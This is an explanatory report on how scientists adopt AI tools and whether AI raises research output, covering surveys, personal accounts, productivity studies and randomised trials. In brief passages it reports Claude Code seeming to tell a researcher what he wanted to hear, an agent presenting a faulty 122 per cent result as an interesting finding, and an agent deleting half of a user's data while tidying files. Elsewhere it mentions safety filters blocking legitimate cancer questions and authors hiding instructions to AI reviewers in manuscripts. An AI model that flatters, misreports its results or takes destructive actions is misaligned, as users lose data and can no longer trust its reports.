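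Other researchers are concerned about authorship. A participant in Gautam and Choi's study hesitates to use AI for literature reviews because she uses a review to explain how her own work builds on other papers, not just to list what each one did, so handing it over would mean handing over her argument. Sarah Demers, a physicist at Yale, refuses to let AI write her emails, according to Quanta Magazine's *In an Age of AI, a Physicist Seeks What Endures* (2026). Improving the quality of AI-written emails would do little to address that kind of objection.

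Among the programmers, refusing to use AI on ethical grounds was as common as wanting to keep their skills. Twenty-five of the 45 answers that raised ethics mentioned the environment. Others objected to the AI industry's conduct or called training on other people's work "basically theft". Some scientists weigh these harms against the benefit, including one who wrote that the environmental and social harms weren't worth the small amount of time AI would save. That person might think differently if AI saved a lot of time, but an objection to theft doesn't depend on how much time is saved. In the survey of university staff, ethical concerns were most common among teaching staff outside science and engineering.

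The environmental objection to AI is strongest when it concerns the industry as a whole. In Skeptical Science's *The AI-Augmented Scientist* (March 2026), climate scientist Zeke Hausfather estimates that a typical query uses about 0.3 watt-hours, including a share of the energy for training. By his figures, a ten-mile round-trip commute in a petrol car uses as much energy as 30,000 queries, or about 9 kilowatt-hours. Agents use far more energy than chatbots, and Messing and Tucker cite an anecdotal estimate of over one kilowatt-hour for a full day. On that estimate, a scientist who ran an agent all day would use roughly a ninth as much energy as that commute.

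But one person's use is small in almost any industry, and the total is growing quickly. Hausfather calculates that if data centres raised American electricity use by 10 per cent, and gas supplied all of the increase, the country's emissions would rise by 2.5 per cent. He concludes that this would make climate goals harder to reach but would not change temperatures in 2100 very much. A colleague could accept all of his numbers and still not want to support the expansion.

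### Four accounts of a changed mind

In *Agentic AI and Social Science Research Practice* (23 January 2026), the political scientist Tom Pepinsky says he tried AI tools for more than a year, mostly to find out what they could not do, such as draw maps. He had concluded that they were useless for serious research that involves new prose, because they invented references. Then he gave Claude Code, which he had not heard of a month earlier, data sets to clean, analyse and plot. It wrote and ran the code better and faster than he could, and he now calls it a game-changer for social scientists.

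He did not change his mind about the rest. The references were still unreliable, and in several tests Claude Code misinterpreted its own regression results and seemed to be guessing what he wanted to hear. He fears that this will make p-hacking (trying analyses until one gives a publishable result) easier. With a data set and a codebook, he can get a draft article in ten minutes in which the statistics are probably right but the interpretation is probably wrong. As an editor of the *Journal of East Asian Studies*, he had already seen at least half a dozen papers that he attributes to AI.

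Pepinsky's explanation is that code follows consistent rules, which a model can learn, while a true reference has to be looked up. Feedback probably matters as much. Faulty code often stops with an error message that the agent can read and act on, but no error appears when a chatbot invents an article. Code that runs without errors can still answer the wrong question, so running it is only a partial check.

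Messing and Tucker, who wrote the Brookings article, already used AI to summarise papers and write bits of code, and were not sceptics when they tried coding agents. Within a month, they had used agents to turn a bare implementation of a statistical method into a documented software package, which took just over a day. They also produced a twenty-page report on how companies responded to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, with the files to reproduce it, in under an hour. They came away expecting agents to change how social scientists work and how universities judge them. But when Messing asked an agent to tidy some files, it deleted half of the data, which he eventually recovered.

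Hausfather's opinion changed more gradually. In 2022 he found GPT-3.5 a novelty that could sometimes fix a bug but invented facts and got stuck in loops of errors. He thought GPT-4 could arguably write better code than a typical scientist. By March 2026 he was planning and reviewing code that Claude Code wrote, and jobs that once took hours or days took minutes.

To show how he works, he asked Claude Code how much of the uncertainty about warming by 2100 comes from the climate's sensitivity to greenhouse gases and how much from the carbon cycle, which determines how much carbon dioxide stays in the air. Claude spent seven minutes on a plan, then two and a half minutes writing the code and running 841 versions of a simple climate model. The answer looked odd because varying the sensitivity alone produced 122 per cent of the spread that came from varying everything. In its summary, Claude called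 this an interesting finding and offered a reason for it.

Hausfather suspected a mistake and asked for a closer comparison. He had wanted Claude to hold gas concentrations constant, but his instructions were loose, and Claude held the gases' total warming effect constant instead. In the climate model, versions with high sensitivity have a weaker warming effect so that they match past temperatures, and holding the effect constant broke this pairing. A corrected run gave sensible results. Hausfather admits that he should have caught the problem in the plan. A user who knew less about climate models could have published the incorrect figure of 122 per cent.

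The physicists Kagan-Kans interviewed for *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026) changed their views much faster. Around May 2026, Suvrat Raju of the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bengaluru gave a frontier model a problem that he had solved but never published. It got the answer wrong but did better than he expected. He and a colleague then collected 50 unpublished problems from other physicists, each about a day's work for a leading expert. By September the best models were solving about 60 per cent of them.

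When the set was complete, GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90 per cent. Raju's team showed it the human solutions to the problems it had apparently missed, and it found errors in those solutions. After corrections, it had solved 49 of the 50, with one prompt per problem and at an average cost of less than $3 per correct answer. Raju slept badly for a couple of nights. He doesn't plan a second set, because he thinks the models have reached the ceiling for well-defined calculations that people can do. He has also stopped taking new doctoral students for now, according to 果壳's *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), a Chinese article on the same physicists.

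One of the faulty solutions was by Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin. He now has Astra check one of his old papers for errors each day, and says it comments on nearly every one, though not every comment identifies a mistake. Faulty answer keys may have misled other physicists too. *Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026) describes an audit in which Yale physicists regraded leading physics benchmarks and found that many of the evaluations were broken and that the models scored close to the top. Sous also warns of failures that the 50 problems didn't test for: over a week on a difficult project, agents drift, make inconsistent choices and forget what they have already established.

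### What such accounts cannot show

These scientists chose to write or talk about AI, and those who tried an agent and were unimpressed probably did not. The accounts are also not independent. Pepinsky tried Claude Code partly because of the political scientist Andrew Hall, and Messing and Tucker quote Hall's warning about agents and copied five of his instructions into their own. Eight computer scientists interviewed for *The Trust Paradox* (2026) also relied more on people they knew and on their own experience than on public rankings of models. David described the same spread by contact for earlier technologies, and it helps explain why whole departments can be enthusiastic or indifferent.

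Some of the scientists had unusual support. Hausfather works at the payments company Stripe, which strongly encourages its staff to use AI, and OpenAI gives Karch a free subscription to an expensive ChatGPT plan. All of them could also recognise a wrong answer in their own field. One clear success is enough to prove that a current model can do a particular job, so their accounts are good evidence of that, but they are poor evidence of how often it succeeds or whether the resulting research is better.

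### Early users of Claude Science

Scientists who tried Claude Science liked its speed more than its judgement. For *Early Verdicts on Claude Science*, Mackenzie interviewed three of them, two of whom, Stephen Francis of the University of California, San Francisco, and Jerome Lecoq of the Allen Institute, had been given early access by Anthropic. Francis uses it to search obscure databases for evidence on the genetics of brain cancer. The next steps it proposes often include his own top three and a couple he had not considered. Some of its suggestions lead nowhere, but his team finds that out sooner.

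Lecoq has Claude write literature reviews, which cover far more papers than a person could and record where each fact came from. He still has to check them for mistakes, and Claude can't read paywalled papers. His main complaint is that it doesn't weigh evidence as a scientist would. Research, he said, is "about doubting the next token", while models are trained to predict it. A good reviewer considers how reliable each study is as well as how many support an idea, and he could get Claude to do this only to some extent.

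Some other problems had little to do with the model's ability. Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons blocked some of Francis's questions about herpesviruses and brain tumours, though he says his work has nothing to do with biosecurity. Early testers asked for a button that makes Claude recheck its output sceptically, and Francis says it noticeably improved accuracy. All three scientists intend to keep using the product. Kelvin Lau, at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, found it more transparent than ordinary Claude, but he worries that laboratory heads short of grant money will use AI instead of hiring young scientists.

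A physicist who blogs as 4gravitons was not surprised that Claude Science could take a significant next step in an existing line of theoretical physics for about $1,000, because he had followed what others were doing with such tools. He expects people who haven't to be much more surprised.

### Which reasons better models remove

The programmers mentioned reasons for not using AI 302 times, and grouping these mentions shows roughly how many of the obstacles better models could remove. About 29 per cent concern how well the tools work, including wasted time, wrong answers, unusual software and technical problems. Another 30 per cent concern need and knowledge, such as having little programming to do, being happy with existing tools or not knowing the new ones. About 36 per cent concern ethical objections or a wish to protect skills, privacy and the pleasure of programming.

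Complaints about performance are the easiest to resolve, and for code much of the improvement has already happened. Pepinsky, Hausfather and Raju all changed their minds after watching a model do a job they knew well. Doubts about interpretation and judgement are more persistent. Pepinsky complained in January that AI misread results, and Lecoq made a similar complaint in the summer that it failed to weigh evidence, although they tested different products on different work.

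Better models have a mixed effect on people who see no need for AI. A biologist who runs the same short script on each new data set gains almost nothing from a stronger model. But agents can make new kinds of work possible, which a person is unlikely to list as a need. Hausfather had never built a website before he used Claude Code, and he can now make one in a day.

Better models could even strengthen the case for protecting one's skills. Students have to read a chatbot's code if it often makes mistakes, but they have little reason to read the code of an agent that is nearly always right. If students who rely on agents never learn to spot a result like Hausfather's 122 per cent, fewer people will be able to check the work. Scientists also disagree about how much will be left for them to do. At a meeting reported by Physics World, the physicist Matthew Ginsberg, who works for Google DeepMind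 but was speaking for himself, argued that asking good questions is still entirely the work of humans.

Rules and confidentiality depend more on institutions than on models. Demers is leading the American Physical Society's effort to write a policy statement on AI. In Ithaka's survey, about 70 per cent of biomedical researchers said guidance from publishers and funders would be at least moderately helpful, while 57 per cent said the same of support from their own employer. Universities had mostly been referring researchers to publishers and funders already.

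## Whether heavier use improves research

Closing the gap is worthwhile only if scientists who use AI more do better research as a result. AI users publish more than their colleagues, but the best-known estimate of the difference comes from a method that can show a large gain where there is none. Evidence on the quality and range of the research is thinner and mixed. Even when AI speeds up some steps of a project, the overall gain is limited because the other steps take as long as before.

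### How much more AI users publish

In *Science*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared how many preprints authors posted before and after they began writing with AI. Their data cover January 2018 to June 2024 and include 1.2 million preprints on arXiv (mostly mathematics, physics and computer science), 221,000 on bioRxiv (biology) and 676,000 on SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities). To detect AI use, they compared word frequencies much as Liang and colleagues did, using pre-2023 abstracts rewritten by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 as samples of AI text. They counted a later abstract as AI-assisted if its word frequencies were close enough to those of the rewrites. They treated an author as an adopter from the first such abstract onward. They left out the core fields of AI research, where output was growing fast anyway.

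They then compared adopters with similar authors who had no AI-assisted abstract. In essence the calculation is

effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (non-adopters after − non-adopters before)

Comparing adopters with their own past removes lasting differences between people, such as some being more prolific, and subtracting the change among non-adopters removes whatever happened to everybody. Measured this way, adopters' output rose by 36.2 per cent on arXiv, 52.9 per cent on bioRxiv and 59.8 per cent on SSRN relative to non-adopters. The rises were larger for authors who probably write in a second language. They ranged from 43.0 per cent on arXiv to 89.3 per cent on bioRxiv for people with Asian names at Asian institutions, compared with 23.7 to 46.2 per cent for people with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries.

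The method's weak point is how it dates adoption. An author becomes an adopter by posting a paper, so the method uses output to choose the group whose output it then measures. In a placebo test by Renault and colleagues, the method produced similar rises in output even when AI had no effect.

A simplified case shows how this can happen. Suppose AI does nothing for productivity, every author posts two papers a year on average at random times, and the detector flags one paper in five. Authors with no flagged paper will average only 1.6 papers a year (2 × 0.8), because anyone who posted more was more likely to set off the detector. The others carry on posting two a year after their first flagged paper. They look 25 per cent more productive, although nobody has gained anything. If the detector flags a share q of all papers, the false gain is

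q / (1 − q)

At two papers in five, the figure is 67 per cent. The larger rises for second-language authors could therefore also be partly false, because these authors use AI editing more and the detector would flag more of their papers.

In this simple case the detector would have to flag about 27 per cent of papers to produce the whole arXiv rise, and 37 per cent for SSRN, which is more than most estimates of AI editing in that period. But real authors have busy and quiet spells rather than posting at random, and some leave research. This adds to the false gain, because someone who posted a paper last month is clearly still active, while the comparison group may include people who have since graduated or changed jobs.

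Kusumegi and colleagues warn that the adoption date may depend on how productive an author is, and that people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't. The rise remained when they tried other detection methods and thresholds, but those checks only change which papers count as AI-assisted, and an author would still have to post a paper to count as an adopter. The placebo test shows that the published percentages are no guide to the size of the benefit. AI may still have had an effect, and it would be surprising if help with English saved a second-language author no time. Anthropic's finding that social scientists who use coding agents post more working papers has a related weakness, because those people also chose to use the tool.

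In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or findings of a paper by one of its doctoral students, and asked for the paper's withdrawal. The paper, posted in November 2024, had seemed to provide what was otherwise missing, a large randomised comparison inside working laboratories, and prominent economists had praised it. It described a large company that had supposedly introduced an AI tool for designing materials to its scientists in random order, and reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44 per cent more materials and filed 39 per cent more patents. None of these figures counts as evidence, though they still appear in older articles and talks about AI and science.

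### Whether the papers are any better

Even a genuine rise in output would not mean better research. Kusumegi and colleagues examined quality indirectly, by asking whether polished writing still goes with good work. They measured the complexity of the writing with the Flesch Reading Ease score, which is

206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

and reversed its sign, so that longer words and sentences score higher. As a rough measure of quality they used whether a preprint from 2023 or later had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

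More complex writing went with a better chance of publication among papers without signs of AI, but a worse chance among AI-assisted papers. The same reversal appeared with two other measures of complexity and with a measure of promotional language. It also appeared in reviewers' scores for all 7,243 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a leading machine learning conference. The ICLR check matters because many preprints from early 2024 had not had time to reach a journal.

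The reversal does not show that AI made the research worse. The comparison is among AI-assisted papers, and those with the most elaborate prose may be the ones whose authors left most of the writing to the model, which researchers with weak results have a motive to do. But the reversal does make papers harder to judge. A reviewer who used to take fluent, precise prose as a sign of care now has to examine the methods instead, which takes longer. Kusumegi and colleagues fear that editors will fall back on an author's reputation and institution. If they do, the authors who gained most from help with English could lose much of that advantage.

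### The range of topics

AI could also affect which questions scientists choose. Hao, Xu and colleagues argue in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) that AI helps individual careers while narrowing science as a whole. The latest version of their study covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a small language model to recognise papers that used AI methods, and it found 310,957 (0.75 per cent).

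Their measure of breadth is called knowledge extent. Another model, SPECTER 2.0, converts each paper into 768 numbers that work like coordinates, with papers on similar topics close together. The researchers draw a random batch of papers and measure the "diameter" of the space it covers. The median diameter was 4.63 per cent smaller for AI papers than for other papers. AI papers were more tightly clustered in all six disciplines and in more than 70 per cent of over two hundred subfields.

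Hao and colleagues found that the availability of large data sets best explained where AI papers concentrated, while a topic's popularity and funding made almost no difference. Papers that cite the same AI paper also cite one another 22 per cent less often than papers that cite the same non-AI paper. Some covered nearly the same topic without citing each other, which suggests that researchers were duplicating work without knowing it. Hao and colleagues call these groups of papers "lonely crowds".

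However, AI papers can cover less ground than other papers without science as a whole contracting. The total ground covered would shrink only if scientists had abandoned other topics to write the AI papers, and comparing batches of papers cannot show whether they did. AI papers are also only 0.75 per cent of the total, so any effect on science so far would be small. In the same study, papers that cite an AI paper cover slightly more ground (3.46 per cent) than those that cite a comparable non-AI paper, so AI work seems to start from fewer places but doesn't lead to narrower research afterwards.

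The AI in this study also consisted mostly of older methods for sorting and classifying data, rather than the frontier models this report covers. Those methods need a large data set, whereas a historian or theorist can use a chatbot without any data. Hao and colleagues report that results since 2023 are consistent with those from earlier periods, but describe the newer results as preliminary.

Hao and colleagues report that scientists who adopt AI publish 3.02 times as many papers as those who don't, receive 4.84 times as many citations and become project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But they counted anyone who had ever published an AI paper as an adopter. If AI papers were a random 0.75 per cent of all papers, someone with 3 papers would have a 2 per cent chance of being an adopter, and someone with 30 papers would have a 20 per cent chance (1 − 0.9925^30). Prolific scientists would therefore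 be overrepresented among adopters even if AI did nothing for them. The advantage held when Hao and colleagues compared people with similar early careers, but they accept that they cannot fully establish that AI caused it.

By contrast, Kusumegi and colleagues found signs of broader reading. They had records of 246 million views and downloads of arXiv papers, including which search engine had sent the reader. Microsoft added a GPT-4 chatbot to Bing in February 2023, so the researchers compared visits from Bing and Google before and after. Bing users began opening books 26.3 per cent more often than Google users, and the works they opened became about two months newer. The launch date did not depend on any author's output, so this comparison is sounder than the one on productivity, although the chatbot may have drawn different people to Bing. In the study's other data, authors who adopted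 AI were 11.9 per cent more likely to cite books, and cited slightly newer and less famous work.

Both studies could be right. A scientist might read more widely because of a chatbot and still choose a problem with plenty of data because AI can make progress on it. Nobody has yet measured how coding agents affect the range of questions scientists study.

### More papers for the same reviewers

Even if all the additional papers were sound, reviewers would still have to read them. In November 2026, STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, publicly listed 1,665 submissions for its 2027 edition, up from about 800 for each of the two previous editions.

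The increase came despite new rules that should have discouraged careless submissions. No author may submit more than five papers, submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video of an author explaining the work. The programme committee introduced the rules because it believes AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors and reviewers may still use AI.

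The video requirement is unusual because it tries to check the author as well as the paper. A computer can verify a proof in Lean, but it can't tell whether the person submitting it knows why it works or could answer a question about it. The video also takes each author a few hours, which adds little to a year's work but a lot to an afternoon's. The rule isn't hard to evade, since a model can write the script. A group of theory researchers has proposed something similar for jobs, according to a November post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow. They want hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, and to test how well the candidate understands them.

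Nobody has shown how much of the doubling at STOC is due to AI, though it is hard to think of another cause large enough. Some of the additional papers may be very good, since AI models have solved many open problems this year. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 publications and institutional records, cautions that the ease of producing papers with AI does not by itself prove that AI caused a rise in submissions. It still concludes that trustworthy evaluation is now the bottleneck in scholarly publishing. Models can write and revise papers quickly, but checking the evidence and judging what is new still take a lot of work.

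More submissions can lower a conference's standard even if its reviewers work as carefully as before. Suppose that 200 of 800 submissions deserve a place, and that reviewers accept 80 per cent of the deserving papers and 20 per cent of the rest. They accept 160 good papers and 120 others, so 57 per cent of the programme is good. Now suppose there are 1,665 submissions and 250 deserve a place. With the same reviewing, the conference accepts 200 good papers and 283 others, so 41 per cent of the programme is good. The field gains from the extra good papers, but readers have more trouble finding them. In practice, overworked reviewers would probably also make more mistakes.

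### Why faster tasks speed up research less

Reviewing is one example of a general rule about speeding up work that has several steps. Suppose a project takes 100 days, half of them on analysis and writing and half at the bench. If AI makes the analysis and writing ten times faster, they take 5 days instead of 50. The project now takes 55 days, so it runs only about 1.8 times faster. In general, if AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor of s, the whole project speeds up by

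S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI speeds up only half of a research project, the whole project can never run more than twice as fast, however fast AI becomes at that half. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who used a version of it in the 1960s to argue that adding processors to a computer has diminishing returns.

In the 55-day project, bench work takes up 91 per cent of the time. Cutting the bench time by a fifth would save 10 days, while an AI that did everything else instantly would save only 5. Bench work is now the bottleneck, so a laboratory that keeps buying better models for its analysis would do better to spend the money on speeding up bench work.

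This makes the time savings that scientists report look less dramatic. The scientists OpenAI surveyed estimated that work of the same quality would take 1.9 times as long without AI. If that is right for, say, 38 per cent of a project and AI plays no part in the rest, the whole project runs about 1.2 times as fast. Liao and colleagues likewise say in their introduction that gains in some tasks may do little for science if other essential tasks remain bottlenecks. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Mihai Codreanu, who co-led Google's study, says that the kinds of work AI may not yet do well still hold back discovery. His survey found growing backlogs of untested hypotheses, which fits this view.

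Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers, describes the same shift. Agents make it easy to generate ideas, but testing them remains slow and expensive, partly because robots can't make cells grow faster. Mathematics can avoid some of this delay because computers can check proofs, but people still have to understand the results. Thang Luong, who leads one of the company's mathematics projects, expects "proof indigestion", with AI producing breakthroughs faster than humans can review them. This diagnosis suits Google, since the company sells the agents that produce the ideas and the essay recommends that governments pay for more laboratories to test them, but the survey evidence also supports the diagnosis.

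Amdahl's law assumes that the work stays the same, but a scientist can change it. She can run more projects at once, starting a second while the cells for the first are growing. She can also choose better experiments. If a laboratory can test 20 hypotheses a year and one in ten proves right, it makes two discoveries a year. An AI that raised the proportion to one in five would double the discoveries without making any test faster.

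In a case described by Google DeepMind, Gary Peltz of Stanford looked for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a kind of scarring. He picked two from his own reading, and Co-Scientist, the company's agent for generating hypotheses, picked three. In tests on human liver cells, two of Co-Scientist's drugs blocked the scarring and neither of Peltz's helped. The result is encouraging but could easily be luck. If two of the five drugs work, chance alone would put both among Co-Scientist's three 30 per cent of the time. To find out whether agents choose better, researchers would have to run the same comparison on dozens of problems and report every result.

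### Anthropic's scenarios

Anthropic used its study of research sessions to estimate how much faster science could become. It first estimated that current AI could take over between 27 and 52 per cent of the hours that a new piece of research takes, with a median of 38 per cent, if scientists used all of its capability, according to 新智元. This comes close to measuring the gap itself, since it compares full use of today's models with the hours research takes.

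The study then used an economic model to convert the hours into output. The table gives the results as reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), a news article on the study.

| Field | Current AI, fully used | All non-physical steps automated |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 2.02 times the output | 15 to 16 times |
| Computer science | 1.96 times | 15 to 16 times |
| Chemistry | 1.41 times | 3 to 4 times |

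The figures in the column for current AI are close to those given by Amdahl's law. If AI takes over a share f of the hours and does that work instantly, output rises to 1/(1 − f) times its original level, which is 1.4 times at 27 per cent, 1.6 times at the median and 2.1 times at 52 per cent. By the same reasoning, a 16-fold rise implies that people would do only about 6 per cent of the work in computer science and statistics.

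For the laboratory sciences, the simple formula gives a smaller gain than Anthropic's estimate. Researchers in biology, chemistry and materials science spend about 40 per cent of their research time on physical work. If only that work remained, output would rise to 2.5 times its current level (1/0.4), not three to four times. Anthropic's model holds the research budget constant, so money matters as well as hours, and physical work may account for less than 40 per cent of the cost if technicians and students do much of it. The model may also allow for scientists doing more of the cheap steps for each experiment, which would help them choose better experiments.

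According to *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서*, Anthropic presents these figures as scenarios that depend on assumptions, not as forecasts. The main assumption is the share of work that AI can take over. A language model produced most of the study's key measures, including the scores for how well AI could do each task. The scenarios also assume that AI use is widespread. They do not fully account for the cost of equipment and materials, although a chemist who runs 1.41 times as many projects will need more of both. They also do not fully account for the quality of the hypotheses. If scientists pursue their best ideas first, the additional projects will be worth less than the earlier ones.

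The assumption that could matter most concerns work that Anthropic left out. Its figure for research time, equal to 14.6 hours of a 40-hour week, excludes peer review, which grows with the number of papers. Suppose a scientist now spends 2 hours a week on reviewing, AI doesn't speed that up, and every paper gets as much attention as it does today. If output rises to m times its present level, reviewing takes 2m hours and leaves 16.6 − 2m for research. With research running s times faster,

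m = s(16.6 − 2m) / 14.6

When s is 2, the scenario for current AI, output rises to 1.8 times its original level, so reviewing reduces the gain only slightly. When s is 16, output rises to only 5.7 times its original level, and the scientist spends more than 11 hours a week reading other people's papers and about 5 on her own research. If AI also halved the time each review takes, output would rise to 8.7 times its original level. That would require AI reviews that editors can trust, but Wang and colleagues report that some authors have already hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts.

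## Randomized experiments on getting scientists to use AI

Nearly all the evidence so far compares scientists who chose to use AI with scientists who didn't. Two large experiments instead assigned AI help at random. In one, researchers emailed AI-written criticism of some 15,000 manuscripts to their authors, which led to about one extra revision for every 200 papers. In the other, 400 social scientists got two months of free access to Claude Code. Six months after the start, they were more likely than a control group to use coding agents regularly and had begun more projects, but they had not clearly produced more papers.

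### Why chance should decide who gets the offer

Suppose a university offers everyone a free subscription. Over the next two years, the scientists who accept publish four papers each and those who decline publish three. The difference of one paper mixes two things:

observed difference = effect of the subscription + difference that would have existed anyway

Scientists who accept a subscription may already be more productive, have more money or write more code. Statisticians can adjust for traits they have recorded, but nobody has a good record of eagerness. If the university assigns subscriptions by lottery instead, eager scientists are split roughly equally between the two groups, and the last term averages to zero.

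The university then has to compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't, including people who ignored it. Leaving those people out would bring the eagerness problem back. Researchers call the result the intent-to-treat effect, and it is usually smaller than the effect on people who actually use the tool:

effect on people who use the tool because of the offer = effect of the offer / share of people who use the tool because of it

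If an offer raises average output by 0.2 papers and gets 40 per cent of people to use the tool, those people gain 0.5 papers on average (0.2/0.4). This assumes that the offer does not change the output of the other 60 per cent.

### Criticism by email

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, started with 34,340 preprints first posted on arXiv between January and June 2024. They randomly assigned papers within each of 150 fields to a feedback group or a control group. They then dropped the 3,320 papers whose authors had posted a new version before the feedback emails went out, since the feedback could not have influenced those revisions. This left 15,542 papers in the feedback group and 15,478 in the control group, with 45,466 authors in 133 countries and regions.

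For each paper in the feedback group, a system built on a language model read the first version and produced a review, alternative titles and a grammar check. The authors received an email linking to a private web page with the results. Authors in the control group were not contacted. The emails went out in June and August 2024, one to five months after the papers first appeared. Nobody had to sign up, so the sample included authors with no interest in AI, whom volunteer studies tend to miss.

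The researchers counted the new versions that authors posted in the following month. The feedback group averaged 0.044 per paper, 12.55 per cent more than the control group's 0.039. That is fewer than 80 extra revisions across the whole feedback group. A rough calculation from these averages suggests that the true increase is between about 1 and 24 per cent.

Revising a paper doesn't necessarily improve it. Wang and colleagues compared old and new versions and found that the feedback and control groups differed very little in corrections to language and formatting. The comparison also gave suggestive evidence that authors who received feedback made more substantive changes, for example to claims of novelty. Any email about a paper might prompt its author to revise it, whether or not it contains feedback. Wang and colleagues didn't send the control group an email without feedback because people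 might have taken it for spam. Emailing them a link to recent papers on the same topic would have been a reasonable alternative.

To measure later use of AI, the team estimated the share of AI text in the abstracts of preprints that the authors posted over the next twelve months. They used the word-counting method that Liang and colleagues developed, and included only authors whose earlier abstracts had scored 10 per cent or less. The average was 15.0 per cent for authors who had received feedback and 14.2 per cent for the control group, a relative increase of 5.29 per cent. The control group's score had risen by at least four points without any email, about five times the difference between the two groups.

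This measure is indirect, because nobody observed whether the authors used a model, and word counts miss AI used for analysis or ideas. The detector makes more mistakes with some writers than others, but random assignment spreads those mistakes evenly over both groups. Some bias could remain because only the feedback group had read a page of AI-written criticism of their work, and they may have picked up some of its vocabulary. That effect is probably tiny, but it could still matter because the difference between the groups is also tiny.

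The emails had the largest effects on authors who probably get the least criticism from colleagues. The table shows the increases relative to similar authors or papers in the control group. An author's h-index, a measure of standing, is the largest number h such that the author has h papers with at least h citations each.

| Group | Rise in revisions | Rise in AI text in later abstracts |
|---|---|---|
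| All | 12.6% | 5.3% |
| No author based in an English-speaking country | 19.9% | 8.2% |
| Fewer references | 26.4% | 6.3% |
| Lower h-index | 20.2% | 7.0% |
| Earlier career | 18.9% | 6.2% |

In the opposite groups, such as senior authors, the effects were small enough to be due to chance. That doesn't prove the groups differ, because noise can make the same underlying effect clear in one group and unclear in another. The four rows also overlap heavily, since young researchers usually have a low h-index. Still, all four show the same pattern, and the finding makes sense. A doctoral student at a small university often can't ask three friends to read a draft the way a well-connected professor can.

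The figures include authors who never opened the email, so the effect on those who read the criticism must have been larger. If a fifth of the authors read it, for example, it would have led to one extra revision for every 40 papers whose authors read it. Even then, most readers would not have revised their papers within a month.

### Free Claude Code for social scientists

The randomised part of Anthropic's study of social scientists began in March 2026, and the results came out on 7 December. Lyttelton and Wilmers, two sociologists running the study at MIT, had invited researchers ranging from third-year doctoral students to full professors. Participants had to work with quantitative data and share an empirical paper from the previous six months. Of the 1,208 participants, the team separately followed the 248 who already used coding agents. It randomly assigned the other 960 by department,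 so that colleagues would get the same treatment.

The treatment group of 400 people received tutorials and two months of Claude Max, worth about $200 (송, 2026, *클로드 코드 받은 연구자, 프로젝트는 14% 늘었지만 논문 성과는 뚜렷한 차이 없었다*). The other 560 people were the control group. The team registered its outcomes in advance and surveyed everyone again after three and six months. At six months, 82 per cent of the treatment group and 79 per cent of the control group replied.

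By then 46 per cent of the treatment group used coding agents regularly, compared with 27 per cent of the control group. Nobody in either group had done so at the start. The offer therefore accounts for about 19 of the 46 points, though without a control group it would have appeared to account for all of them. The free period had ended months earlier, but 31 per cent of the treatment group were paying for Claude Max themselves, compared with 14 per cent of the control group. More than half of the treatment group were not regular users, even though they had volunteered for the study and received tutorials and a free subscription.

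The next table compares both the treatment group and the existing users with the control group. In Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored the quality of the papers and estimated how much effort each would have taken a capable team using tools from before 2023.

| Compared with the control group | Received free access at random | Already used coding agents |
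|---|---|---|
| Empirical projects started | +14% | +24% |
| Papers posted, submitted or resubmitted | +3.5% | +27% |
| Quality score | +0.02 standard deviations | +0.28 |
| Estimated effort | +0.05 standard deviations | +0.24 |

The right-hand column shows what a comparison of users and non-users would find. If coding agents caused the whole difference, randomly assigned access should have raised the number of papers by much more than 3.5 per cent. The columns aren't perfectly comparable, because existing users had more practice and used AI in more parts of their research, while the treatment group includes people who barely used the tool. But much of the existing users' lead probably comes from the kind of people they are.

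The figure for papers has a 95 per cent confidence interval from −6.4 to +14.5 per cent, so the trial had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise of about 15 per cent and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Six months is also short for social science, where a project begun in March could easily lead to a good paper in 2027.

The rise in projects is clearer, but participants reported it themselves and knew whether they had received the gift. An agent can also easily produce a folder of code and a few charts in an afternoon, which some people may count as a project. According to 郑's *Anthropic 最新研究* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Leiphone, the offer raised use by about 0.9 hours a day on average, and three extra hours a day went with about one more project in six months. The treatment group therefore started about 0.3 more projects per person. The estimate assumes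 that the offer affected projects only through time spent using AI, and not, for example, by making people feel they ought to start something.

The treatment group mostly used the extra AI help in the middle of a project. They were more likely than the control group to use AI to clean data (34 per cent against 25), run analyses (42 against 35) and check whether results held under different assumptions (39 against 28), but hardly differed in using it for ideas or research design. This may explain why they did not produce more papers. Among researchers who didn't use agents, 56 per cent said getting data was at least a moderate constraint on their work and 49 per cent said the same of writing, but only 34 per cent said so of cleaning data and coding. In the treatment group, 55 per cent said coding had become faster or easier, but only 6 per cent said they had more time to think or write. Amdahl's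 law predicts little overall gain when a tool speeds up a step that isn't the bottleneck.

In an exploratory comparison, people in the treatment group who had spent more time coding than writing before the study produced 23.6 per cent more papers. The team had not registered this comparison in advance, so it needs testing again. The researchers suspect that the command line itself narrowed what people tried, since nothing in it prompts them to ask for help with, say, a discussion section. The chat and desktop versions of the same models might have led to broader use.

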